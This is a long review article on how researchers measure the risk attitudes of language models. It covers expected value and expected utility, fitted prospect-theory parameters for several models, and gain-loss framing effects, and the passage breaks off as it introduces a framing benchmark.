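# Risk attitudes of language model agents and the effect of explicit expected-value scaffolding

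## Expected value, risk attitudes and how they are measured

A risk attitude is a tendency to take or avoid gambles relative to what they pay on average. Economists and psychologists have long measured it by asking people to choose between lotteries. In the last few years, researchers have given large language models the same lotteries.

The risk attitudes of language model agents matter mostly for practical reasons. A language model works as an agent when it carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order, with little supervision between steps. The person or organisation it acts for is called the principal. An agent that invests a principal's savings, or decides whether a symptom can wait until Monday, is taking risks with someone else's money or health, and it can be too bold or too cautious. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study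 from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) count both errors as misalignment with the user.

One proposed remedy is an expected-value scaffold, a procedure that makes a model write down the probability and payoff of each option's possible results, then choose the option with the largest probability-weighted sum of payoffs. Judging this procedure requires knowing what that sum is and what it leaves out.

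### Expected value and expected utility

Suppose a gamble pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, here 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A single play never pays 10 tokens, but that is the average per play over a long run. This is a good reason to care about expected value, and also a reason to doubt that it settles a single choice.

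The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as attractive as the gamble. Someone who would take a sure 8 tokens over the gamble, but would rather gamble than take a sure 7, has a certainty equivalent of about 7.5. A chooser is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value, which is 10 tokens here, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-seeking if it is above. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, and it measures how much the chooser gives up to avoid the uncertainty. In this example it is about 2.5 tokens, a quarter of the expected value.

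Giving up 2.5 tokens need not be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, retells an example from Daniel Bernoulli (1738) that has the same shape as the token gamble. A lottery ticket gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, and the pauper's first 9,000 matter enormously to him. Expected utility takes this into account. It is the same weighted sum with each payoff replaced by its worth to the person who receives it:

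EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where the x's are the outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the person's utility function. If u flattens out as payoffs grow, a person who maximises expected utility is risk-averse in money.

Utilities also cover outcomes that have no price, and their sizes matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's umbrella example, the probability of rain is 60%, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so one should leave it. A procedure that asks a model for payoffs therefore requires it to judge both the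 order and the relative strength of the principal's preferences.

### A coin that most people refuse

A bet on a fair coin wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $110 − 0.5 × $100 = $5, so a risk-neutral chooser accepts it.

Under expected utility theory, whether to accept the bet depends on the chooser's wealth. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook choice, anyone with more than $1,100 should accept. Yet people with far more than that turn down bets like this one. A utility function curved sharply enough to explain these refusals has absurd implications for other bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives a theorem by Matthew Rabin that shows this. If a person maximises expected utility and would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, that person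 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

Prospect theory explains the refusal differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed it to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. The version that researchers now fit to language models comes from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than valuing their total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the stated probability.

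The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses.

The exponent α bends the curve, so that the second hundred dollars counts for less than the first. Lambda (λ) is the coefficient of loss aversion, the extra weight on a loss compared with a gain of the same size. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a separate exponent, δ, in place of γ when the outcome is a loss. An exponent of 1 leaves probabilities as they are. Below 1 (within the range that people show), the function inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones, which is what probability weighting means. With one possible gain and one possible loss, the value of a bet is just w(p)·v(gain) + w(1 − p)·v(loss). For bets with several gains or several losses, the theory applies w to the chance of doing at least so well, or at least so badly, and takes differences.

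Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these estimates, a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 5.5%, a 50% chance about 42% and a 95% chance about 79%.

Now the coin again:

| Step | Heads: win $110 | Tails: lose $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the power 0.88 | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| After loss aversion (× 2.25 for the loss) | 62.6 | −129.5 |
| Decision weight of an even chance | 0.421 | 0.454 |
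| Contribution | +26.3 | −58.8 |

The total is about −32.5 in units of subjective value, not dollars, so a chooser with these parameters refuses the bet. Nearly all of that total comes from λ. With λ set to 1 and nothing else changed, the total is about +0.2 and the bet becomes barely acceptable.

These estimates have become the standard human benchmark, though they come from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory, for three one-hour sessions each. Each student received a flat $25 regardless of their choices. When asked directly how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the students gave a median answer of $202, whereas the median parameters imply about $274. The fitted parameters therefore summarize many choices but do not reproduce each one.

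The pattern of choices underneath is sturdier. Its four parts depend on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss and on how likely it is:

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | risk-seeking in 78% of choices | risk-averse in 88% |
| Losses | risk-averse in 80% | risk-seeking in 87% |

The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its expected value, but valued an even chance of $100 at only $36, below its expected value of $50. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern. The students departed from expected value even though the computer displayed it beside each gamble, which is relevant to expected-value scaffolding.

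### How researchers test a model

Researchers usually measure risk attitudes with a price list. The experimenter keeps one option fixed, raises the value of the other step by step, and finds the row where the chooser switches. The best-known version, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), is a menu of paired lotteries, one safer and one riskier in each row. Tversky and Kahneman instead had students compare each gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven more on a finer scale around the point where the student had switched. They took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest refused as the certainty equivalent.

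Mikaelson and colleagues use the gamble from the start of this section. Their prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and offers it either exactly 5 tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. The model must reply with A or B. They vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, which makes eleven questions, and ask each one 50 times. Repetition matters because a language model normally samples its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce A one time and B the next. The result for each question is therefore a frequency, such as choosing the sure amount in 36 of 50 replies.

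To turn eleven frequencies into one number, they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

Pr(sure amount) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁·x)),

where x is the sure amount on offer. The curve crosses 50% at x = −b₀/b₁, and that is the certainty equivalent. The slope b₁ carries separate information. Two models can both have a certainty equivalent of 7.5 while one takes a sure 7 tokens in 27% of replies and a sure 8 in 73%, and the other hovers at 44% and 56%. Both have the same average attitude, but a principal could rely on the first a good deal more.

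The spacing between the sure amounts on the ladder limits its precision. The two options tie at a sure 10 tokens, so a risk-neutral model that breaks the tie in favour of the sure amount switches between 9 and 10, and perfect neutrality is measured as about 9.5. The older model GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, which is clearly risk-averse and close to the 7.5 that the 1992 human parameters imply for the same gamble.

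Premiums also need care when compared across gambles, because a gamble's range limits how large its premium can be. A gamble between 9 and 11 tokens can never have a premium above 10% of its expected value, however risk-averse the chooser is, while a gamble between 0 and 20 can have one of 100%. When Mikaelson and colleagues pool gambles of different widths, they correct for this by measuring how far along the range from the worst to the best outcome the switch occurs.

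Measuring a certainty equivalent also requires a single switching point. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) were among the first to fit the 1992 formulas to language models, in *LLM economicus?*. Before measuring anything else, they tested whether each of their nine models had a single switching point. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched consistently enough for the formulas to be fitted.

Researchers who want λ and γ as well as a switching point need many gambles, with different probabilities and with losses. (Even odds alone reveal next to nothing about probability weighting.) Ross and colleagues first derived certainty equivalents and then fitted the value and weighting functions to them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, skip that step and fit choice frequencies directly. They assume that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

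Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β·(V(A) − V(B))),

where V is the prospect-theory value of an option and β is decisiveness. With β near zero the choice is a coin toss, and with β very large the better option wins every time. A computer then searches for the parameters that bring the predicted frequencies closest to the observed ones.

The format of the questions can shift the result before any fitting begins. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that people chose the risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the question was part of a list. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that removing some rows from Holt and Laury's list systematically changed people's choices in the remaining rows. An easy precaution with a language model is to ask each row in a fresh conversation that gives no hint of the others.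 Mikaelson and colleagues do this in most of their tests and also alternate which option comes first.

Nearly all of these tests are hypothetical, single choices, and the prompt usually asks which option is better for the model itself, not for a principal it acts for. Researchers have long disputed whether hypothetical choices are good evidence of people's risk attitudes. Tversky and Kahneman saw little difference between students paid a flat fee and students whose pay depended on their choices. They also pointed to an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn three times their normal monthly income and still valued a 5% chance at about three times its expected value. In a follow-up paper, Holt and Laury restated their finding that risk aversion rose sharply when they scaled up real cash payoffs but did not rise significantly when they scaled up hypothetical ones. These findings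 are compatible, because real money seems to change how cautious people are overall without removing oddities such as overvaluing small chances. The overall level of caution is what a principal would most like to know about an agent.

### Two things that fitted numbers cannot settle

A certainty equivalent of 7.5 shows that a chooser avoids the gamble, but not why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility describes two people who both prefer one sure cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other, who is the only one averse to risk as such, enjoys a second cup as much as the first but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum for a chance at more.

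The same thing happens with the tokens. One chooser has the curved utility u(x) = x^0.71 and treats the probabilities exactly as stated. Another values every token equally but gives the better half of the outcomes a weight of 0.375 instead of the stated 0.5. The second chooser follows risk-weighted expected utility, a theory on which a rational person may care more about what happens in the worse cases. Both switch at 7.5, so repeating that one question can't distinguish them, however many times it is asked.

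A different question might distinguish the two choosers. Add 100 tokens to both outcomes, so that the gamble pays 100 or 120. The first chooser now switches at about 109.9, which is almost risk-neutral, because its utility curve is nearly straight in that range. The second switches at 107.5, still 2.5 below the expected value. This test works only if the utility curve is a power curve. With an exponential curve, the first chooser would also switch at 2.5 below the expected value, and the two would again look alike. Distinguishing them therefore always requires an assumption about the shape of u, and we can't check that assumption because we have no independent knowledge of how a model values tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues do not try to separate the two explanations, but they point out that the ambiguity is smaller for a model whose choices maximise the expected number of tokens. Such a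 model could fail to be risk-neutral only if tokens grew more valuable to it as they accumulated and its caution exactly offset this, which would be an odd coincidence.

Ge and colleagues describe a separate problem with measuring loss aversion. One of their questions offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. Every outcome is a loss or zero, so the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the value of both options, and the difference V(A) − V(B) is λ times a quantity that does not depend on λ. The choice rule then multiplies that difference by β, the decisiveness parameter, so only the product β·λ affects the predicted choices. A chooser with λ = 3 and β = 2 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and β = 6, so we cannot distinguish strong loss aversion from decisiveness using choices on questions like this.

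Questions about gains alone can identify β, but that estimate applies to losses only if the chooser is equally decisive about both, which is part of what the questions are meant to test. Mixed gambles work better because they separate the effects of λ and β. In the coin bet, λ multiplies only the loss, so a higher λ raises the gain at which the chooser accepts, while a higher β only makes the switch more abrupt. Ge and colleagues used no mixed gambles, so their main analysis drops λ and estimates separate β values for gains and losses.

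The choices of 360 people they recruited online show how much this can matter. With λ in the model, the best fit for gambles stated as explicit probabilities gave a value exponent of 0.04 and a weighting exponent of 0.13, which would make people extremely risk-averse and almost insensitive to differences in probability. With the two β's instead of λ, the same choices gave 0.87 and 0.79, close to the estimates for most language models. Winning $5,000 is worth about 1.3 times as much as winning $5 under the first estimate and about 400 times as much under the second. Both versions fit the choices about equally well.

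## Loss aversion and probability weighting in language models

Since 2024, researchers have fitted prospect theory to about twenty language models. Their estimates of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, range from 0.01 to 6.3. A model at the low end ignores losses almost completely, while the high end is nearly three times the classic human estimate of 2.25. Part of that spread reflects differences between models, but much of it comes from how the experimenters posed their questions and which formula they fitted. All of the estimates rest on hypothetical lottery choices in which the model plays for itself.

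### Early estimates

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 35 pairs of lotteries, arranged in three lists that economists had designed for fieldwork in Vietnam. Each model went through the lists 300 times. The average loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini and 6.32 for Claude. Jia and colleagues concluded that the models were broadly human-like, though to very different degrees. They did not report how well their formulas fitted the models' choices.

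The estimate of 6.32 is not very reliable. The models named only the last row in which they would take option A, rather than choosing in each row. The instructions required them to switch somewhere, so even a model with no consistent preference produced a single switching point. The list with losses has only seven rows, with large steps near the end. With Claude's average curvature, switching after the fifth row implies a λ of about 4.2, and switching after the sixth implies about 9.2. Claude's average λ also fell to 2.60 when the prompt asked it to imagine a person with a randomly drawn age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence.

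Ross and colleagues could fit their formulas only to GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Using 56 gambles with 100 replies to each, they found weaker loss aversion in these models than in people. The formulas closely reproduced the models' certainty equivalents, with an R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-4 Turbo. A high R² is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because the gambles range from losses to gains. A formula that simply returned each gamble's expected value would probably also account for most of the variation, and the prompt included that expected value beside each gamble.

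### Seven models, choice by choice

A harder test is to predict how often a model takes each option. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used the Vietnamese lists, asked for a separate choice in every row and repeated each row 256 times, for 8,960 choices per model. To get quick, intuitive answers, they switched off reasoning in the open-weight models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values.

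| | Value exponent | λ | Weighting exponent | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
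| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| People (Vietnam) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | | |

The average error is the gap between the predicted and actual frequency of choosing the safer lottery. The pseudo-R² compares the theory's predictions with a coin toss, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best score here, 0.23, is modest, because knowing that the model takes its favoured option 77% of the time would give about the same score. Wang and colleagues treat an average error above 0.20 or a pseudo-R² below 0.10 as a failure, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail on both counts.

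A model can pass and still have an unreliable λ estimate. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 mini both pass, but their λ values of 0.01 and 4.00 are the lower and upper limits of the search range. An estimate at a limit usually means that the best fit lies outside the range or that the data hardly constrain λ. Only seven of the 35 rows contain losses, which probably makes λ harder to estimate.

The value exponent looks much steadier, between 0.43 and 0.60, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as consistent risk aversion. I would not rely on it heavily, because their choice rule has no decisiveness parameter. In the first row, the safer lottery has an expected value of $19 and the riskier one $11.30. Under that rule, a model that valued money linearly would take the safer lottery more than 99.9% of the time. If a risk-neutral model is slightly noisy, the fit therefore has to lower its exponent below 1 to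 account for the noise.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with words. To measure the probability a model assigned to a word such as "likely", they offered it a choice between a "likely" win of $100 and a stated percentage chance of winning $100, and found the percentage at which it chose each equally often. For "likely", this was 65% for Qwen2.5 32B, 50% for GPT-5 mini and 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, while people put it at about 80%. For the five open-weight models, Wang and colleagues also rewrote the lotteries with words and refitted the theory using each model's own percentages for them. λ for Qwen2.5 32B, originally 1.21, ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 depending on which options contained words, whereas the parameters should have stayed the same if only the probabilities mattered.

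For three of the five models, the words that replaced a 10% chance corresponded to a chance of between 22% and 32%. The words matched the percentages closely for Qwen2.5 14B, but its weighting exponent still rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when both options used words. An agent's apparent risk attitude may therefore depend on whether a report gives the chance of success as "20%" or as "doubtful".

### Newer models and a λ close to one

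In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine mostly newer models simpler questions. In each of 30 runs, each model made 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes from 20 pence to £12. A third of the gambles mixed a gain with a loss, a third offered a gain or nothing, and a third a loss or nothing. Marks and Vollberg compared five formulas using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and some version of prospect theory scored best for eight of the nine models.

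| | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
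| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.13 | 1.59 |

The first three columns give each formula's pseudo-R², this time relative to a baseline that predicts the model's overall gambling rate for every choice. Negative values mean the formula does worse than that baseline. The λ values come from the mixed gambles alone.

Llama 4 Maverick has the highest λ, 1.59, but this is not much evidence of loss aversion because none of the money-based formulas describes its choices. The other models range from 0.88 to 1.19. Prospect theory fits best for eight of the nine models, but its advantage is smaller than that count suggests. For GPT-5 nano, plain expected value scores 0.77, and the full theory adds only 0.04. For most of the others, the larger gain comes from treating the value of money as nonlinear, which expected utility also does.

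This partly resolves the apparent disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Both studies found some models that prospect theory describes tolerably and others that it does not describe at all. A formula can also be the best of the five tested and still predict poorly, as happened with GPT-4o mini. Differences in method favour a better fit in the later study, since Marks and Vollberg tested newer models, did not forbid calculation and included a decisiveness parameter. *Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 study, offers some independent support for their low estimates of λ. It also found a λ of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering, using 50:50 gambles with a gain and a loss.

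How far this is from human behaviour depends on which estimate of human loss aversion is used. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite three conflicting estimates from reviews of human experiments. One review of 150 studies put the average λ at 1.96, and another of 17 studies put it at 1.31. Yechiam's own reanalysis of the larger set found only 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. Most of the models in the table are almost indifferent between gains and losses of the same size when compared with the 1.96 estimate, but are similar to people if the 1.07 estimate is used.

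Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine used a larger scale for gains than for losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did. They don't show whether a model feels anything, but they are evidence against a fixed internal scale on which losses count twice as much as gains.

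### Probability weighting

There is less evidence on probability weighting, and it is less consistent. Marks and Vollberg used only even odds, which reveal almost nothing about it. Ross and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities for gains, but that GPT-4 Turbo distorted them more than people do for losses. It was also less reliable than GPT-4 with losses and sometimes chose against the strategy it had just stated, so part of the distortion may be noise.

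Jia and colleagues fitted a different form of weighting function, so their exponents can't be compared with the others, but the weights the functions give to a 10% chance can be. By their estimates, GPT-4 Turbo treated a 10% chance as about 7%, Gemini 1.0 Pro as 13% and Claude 3 Opus as 15%. Adding a random persona to the prompt reversed the direction for two of the three models, with GPT-4 Turbo overweighting small chances and Gemini underweighting them. The published estimates for GPT-4 Turbo on gains therefore include underweighting, overweighting and no probability weighting.

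Five of the seven models in the study by Wang and colleagues look fairly similar to humans in how they weight probabilities. Their exponents turn a 10% chance into 12% to 19%, compared with 17% for the Vietnamese sample. The other two models have extreme exponents. GPT-5 mini's exponent of 2.89 shrinks a 10% chance to about 0.14%. In the last row of the first list, the riskier lottery pays $1,700 with probability 10% and $5 otherwise, so its expected value is $174.50, against $19 for the safer lottery. The fitted parameters imply that GPT-5 mini would still choose the safer one about 69% of the time. The instruction not to calculate may be part of the reason.

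The probabilities that matter most for an agent are often far below 10%, such as those of a server failure, a rare drug reaction or a fraudulent payment. The Vietnamese lists contain no probabilities below 10%, so any claim about such events is an extrapolation. At a probability of 0.1%, the five human-like exponents give weights from 0.2% to 1.8%, a ninefold range, and the choices in the data can't show which weight is right. Yechiam and Tarabeih, summarising earlier work, report that language models, like people, overweight rare events described in a prompt and underweight those they learn about from experience. If that holds for working agents, the same agent could give too much weight to a rare failure described in a manual and too little to one that hasn't yet appeared in its logs.

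### Other causes of the same curve

Several things besides a dislike of losses can produce a fitted λ above 1. One is a tendency to take the sure option when nothing else decides the choice. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested gambled only 11% to 38% of the time when the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value.

Their second experiment shows how such a habit can look like loss aversion. Two models decided whether to buy a stock that would rise by one percentage or fall by another with equal probability. In three of the six conditions, the choices were identical and almost perfectly predictable. The models bought when the possible gain was larger than the loss and declined all 184 bets in which the two were equal. The fitted λ was 1.106. But the closest favourable bet available was a 10% gain against a 9% loss, so with linear values, any λ above 1 and below about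 1.11 predicts the same choices, as does a risk-neutral rule that breaks ties by doing nothing. Marks and Vollberg therefore decline to interpret these estimates. A bet with a 9% gain and a 5% loss would be more informative, since a chooser with linear values and a λ of 2 would refuse it.

A model may also favour or avoid gambling regardless of the amounts. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared expected value and ordinary prospect theory with a version that adds a constant bias towards or away from the gamble, which can differ between gains and losses. The version with the bias fitted best, with an average R² of 0.51. If the formula omits this bias, its effect shows up in the estimates of curvature and loss aversion instead.

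Noise and position bias can also interfere with measurement. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models reliably take an option that is plainly better, but some favour a particular position when two options are nearly identical. On a measure of even-handedness between identical portfolios, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.000 and 0.001, while the best base model scored 0.836. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it matters more in a price list, which locates the switching point from the rows where the options are hardest to separate. Swapping the order of the options, as Marks and Vollberg did, stops the bias from favouring the gamble or the sure amount, though it leaves the choices noisier.

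It is harder to rule out that models are repeating remembered answers. Their training data include decades of papers and textbooks about prospect theory, often with the original questions, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested a related possibility by showing GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B scientific reports on loss aversion and then offering them coin-toss bets. The models' choices were more loss averse when the reports described stronger loss aversion, even though the reports called it a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to asking for imitation. In another of their experiments, the models copied people's arbitrary preference for one of two equally valuable currencies, but did so less when following it meant giving up more expected value. Models may therefore be least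 likely to imitate such preferences when the loss from doing so is clearest.

### Choices that contradict a theory outright

Some patterns of choice contradict expected utility whatever the shape of the utility function, so testing for them avoids some of the problems with fitted parameters. The best known is the Allais paradox. In the version that *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses, people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which also divides both expected utilities by four (taking the utility of nothing as zero), so the ranking should not change. Prospect theory allows the reversal because its weighting function gives extra weight to certain outcomes. With the 1992 human parameters, the drop from 100% to 80% reduces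 the decision weight by almost 40%, while the drop from 25% to 20% reduces it by only about 10%.

Most of the studies that fitted λ could not have detected this pattern. Ross and colleagues, like Marks and Vollberg, included a sure option in every choice, which rules out the second pair. The Vietnamese lists contain no sure options, which rules out the first. There is therefore little evidence on whether current models show the Allais reversal.

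Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test of the same principle on Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, before using the results to alter the model's risk attitude. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. In each of 3,000 successive choices, the model picked between two gambles. The chosen gamble stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the other. Gambles the model tends to choose stay longer, so the time spent in each range of probabilities shows its preferences.

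Expected utility makes a strict prediction about that map. If $0 has a utility of 0, $100 a utility of 1 and $50 a utility of k, a gamble is worth

EU = p₁₀₀ + k·p₅₀,

where p₁₀₀ and p₅₀ are the chances of winning $100 and $50. One extra percentage point of chance at $100 always makes up for losing 1/k points of chance at $50, whatever the rest of the gamble looks like. Equally attractive gambles therefore lie on straight, parallel lines. Prospect theory lets the exchange rate vary, so the lines curve and fan out.

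Gemma's map resembled neither picture. Zhu and colleagues judged this by eye and drew prospect theory with only one set of human-like parameters, so another set might have come closer. The map was also much coarser when they instead asked the model to name the most it would pay for each of the same gambles. Still, a researcher who had fitted either theory to these choices would have obtained a full set of parameters and could not have told from those alone that the theory was wrong.

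As these studies apply them, both theories also assume that the chooser knows the probabilities, which an agent seldom does. Daniel Ellsberg's example, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reproduces, has one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must choose. No single estimate of the second urn's proportions justifies this preference, because red and black cannot both have a probability below 50%. The lotteries used to estimate λ include every probability, in numbers or words, so they cannot show whether language models share this preference. An agent that shared it would pass over good options just because their risks had not been quantified.

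## Gain and loss wording

Even when a prompt states every probability, a model may choose differently if the same options are described in different words. This is called a framing effect. Researchers have mostly studied it by describing the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses.

### The disease problem

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would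 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

Prospect theory attributes the reversal to a change of reference point. People who read "saved" start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while people who read "die" start from zero and count deaths as losses. With the median parameters from 1992, the sure rescue has a subjective value of about 106 and the gamble about 94, so the chooser takes the sure rescue. In the other version, 400 certain deaths have a value of about −195 times λ and the gamble about −157 times λ, so the chooser gambles. λ multiplies both values in any choice between losses alone, so it cannot affect which option is better. The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, and probability weighting strengthens it in the loss version. A model with a λ close to 1, like most of those that Marks and Vollberg tested,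 could still show the full framing effect.

Both programmes save 200 people on average. A risk-neutral chooser could therefore answer differently in the two versions without giving up any expected value, and an expected-value scaffold would rate the programmes equally. Problems like this one detect sensitivity to wording well because little else separates the options, but they can't measure how much expected value a chooser would give up because of it.

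The human effect also varies in size. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report an experiment in which the same people read both versions. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 71% chose the sure option in the gain version and 55% in the loss version. Only about 20% of them showed the framing effect in their own two answers.

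### Six models on similar problems

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four hypothetical scenarios modelled on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They worded each scenario once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. Six models answered without reasoning first, 120 times per wording.

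| | Chose safe option, gain wording | Chose safe option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four information cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models gambled more under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. For four of them, the difference was larger than the 50 percentage points in the original human experiment.

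The last column comes from runs in which a model could open up to four of seven cards before choosing, with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap was much smaller for five of the six models, but the cards may have narrowed it for reasons other than better information. Most of them gave arguments against the gamble, which pushes a model towards the safe option under either wording. Some cards described what the options would keep and others what they would lose, so a model that opened several could see both kinds of wording.

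For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak prompt in which 400 people will die. Without the outbreak topic, their gaps were 3 points or less. These models may have recognised the famous problem, or they may respond to any explicit mention of deaths. Without cards, rewording a scenario within the same frame also changed one model's gap by 50 points. A single scenario in a single wording is therefore a poor measure of a model's framing effect.

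### Framing in high-stakes advice

People who ask a model for advice usually describe one action, give some idea of its chances and ask what to do, rather than offering a choice between a sure thing and a lottery. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., October 2026) introduced FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark for this kind of question.

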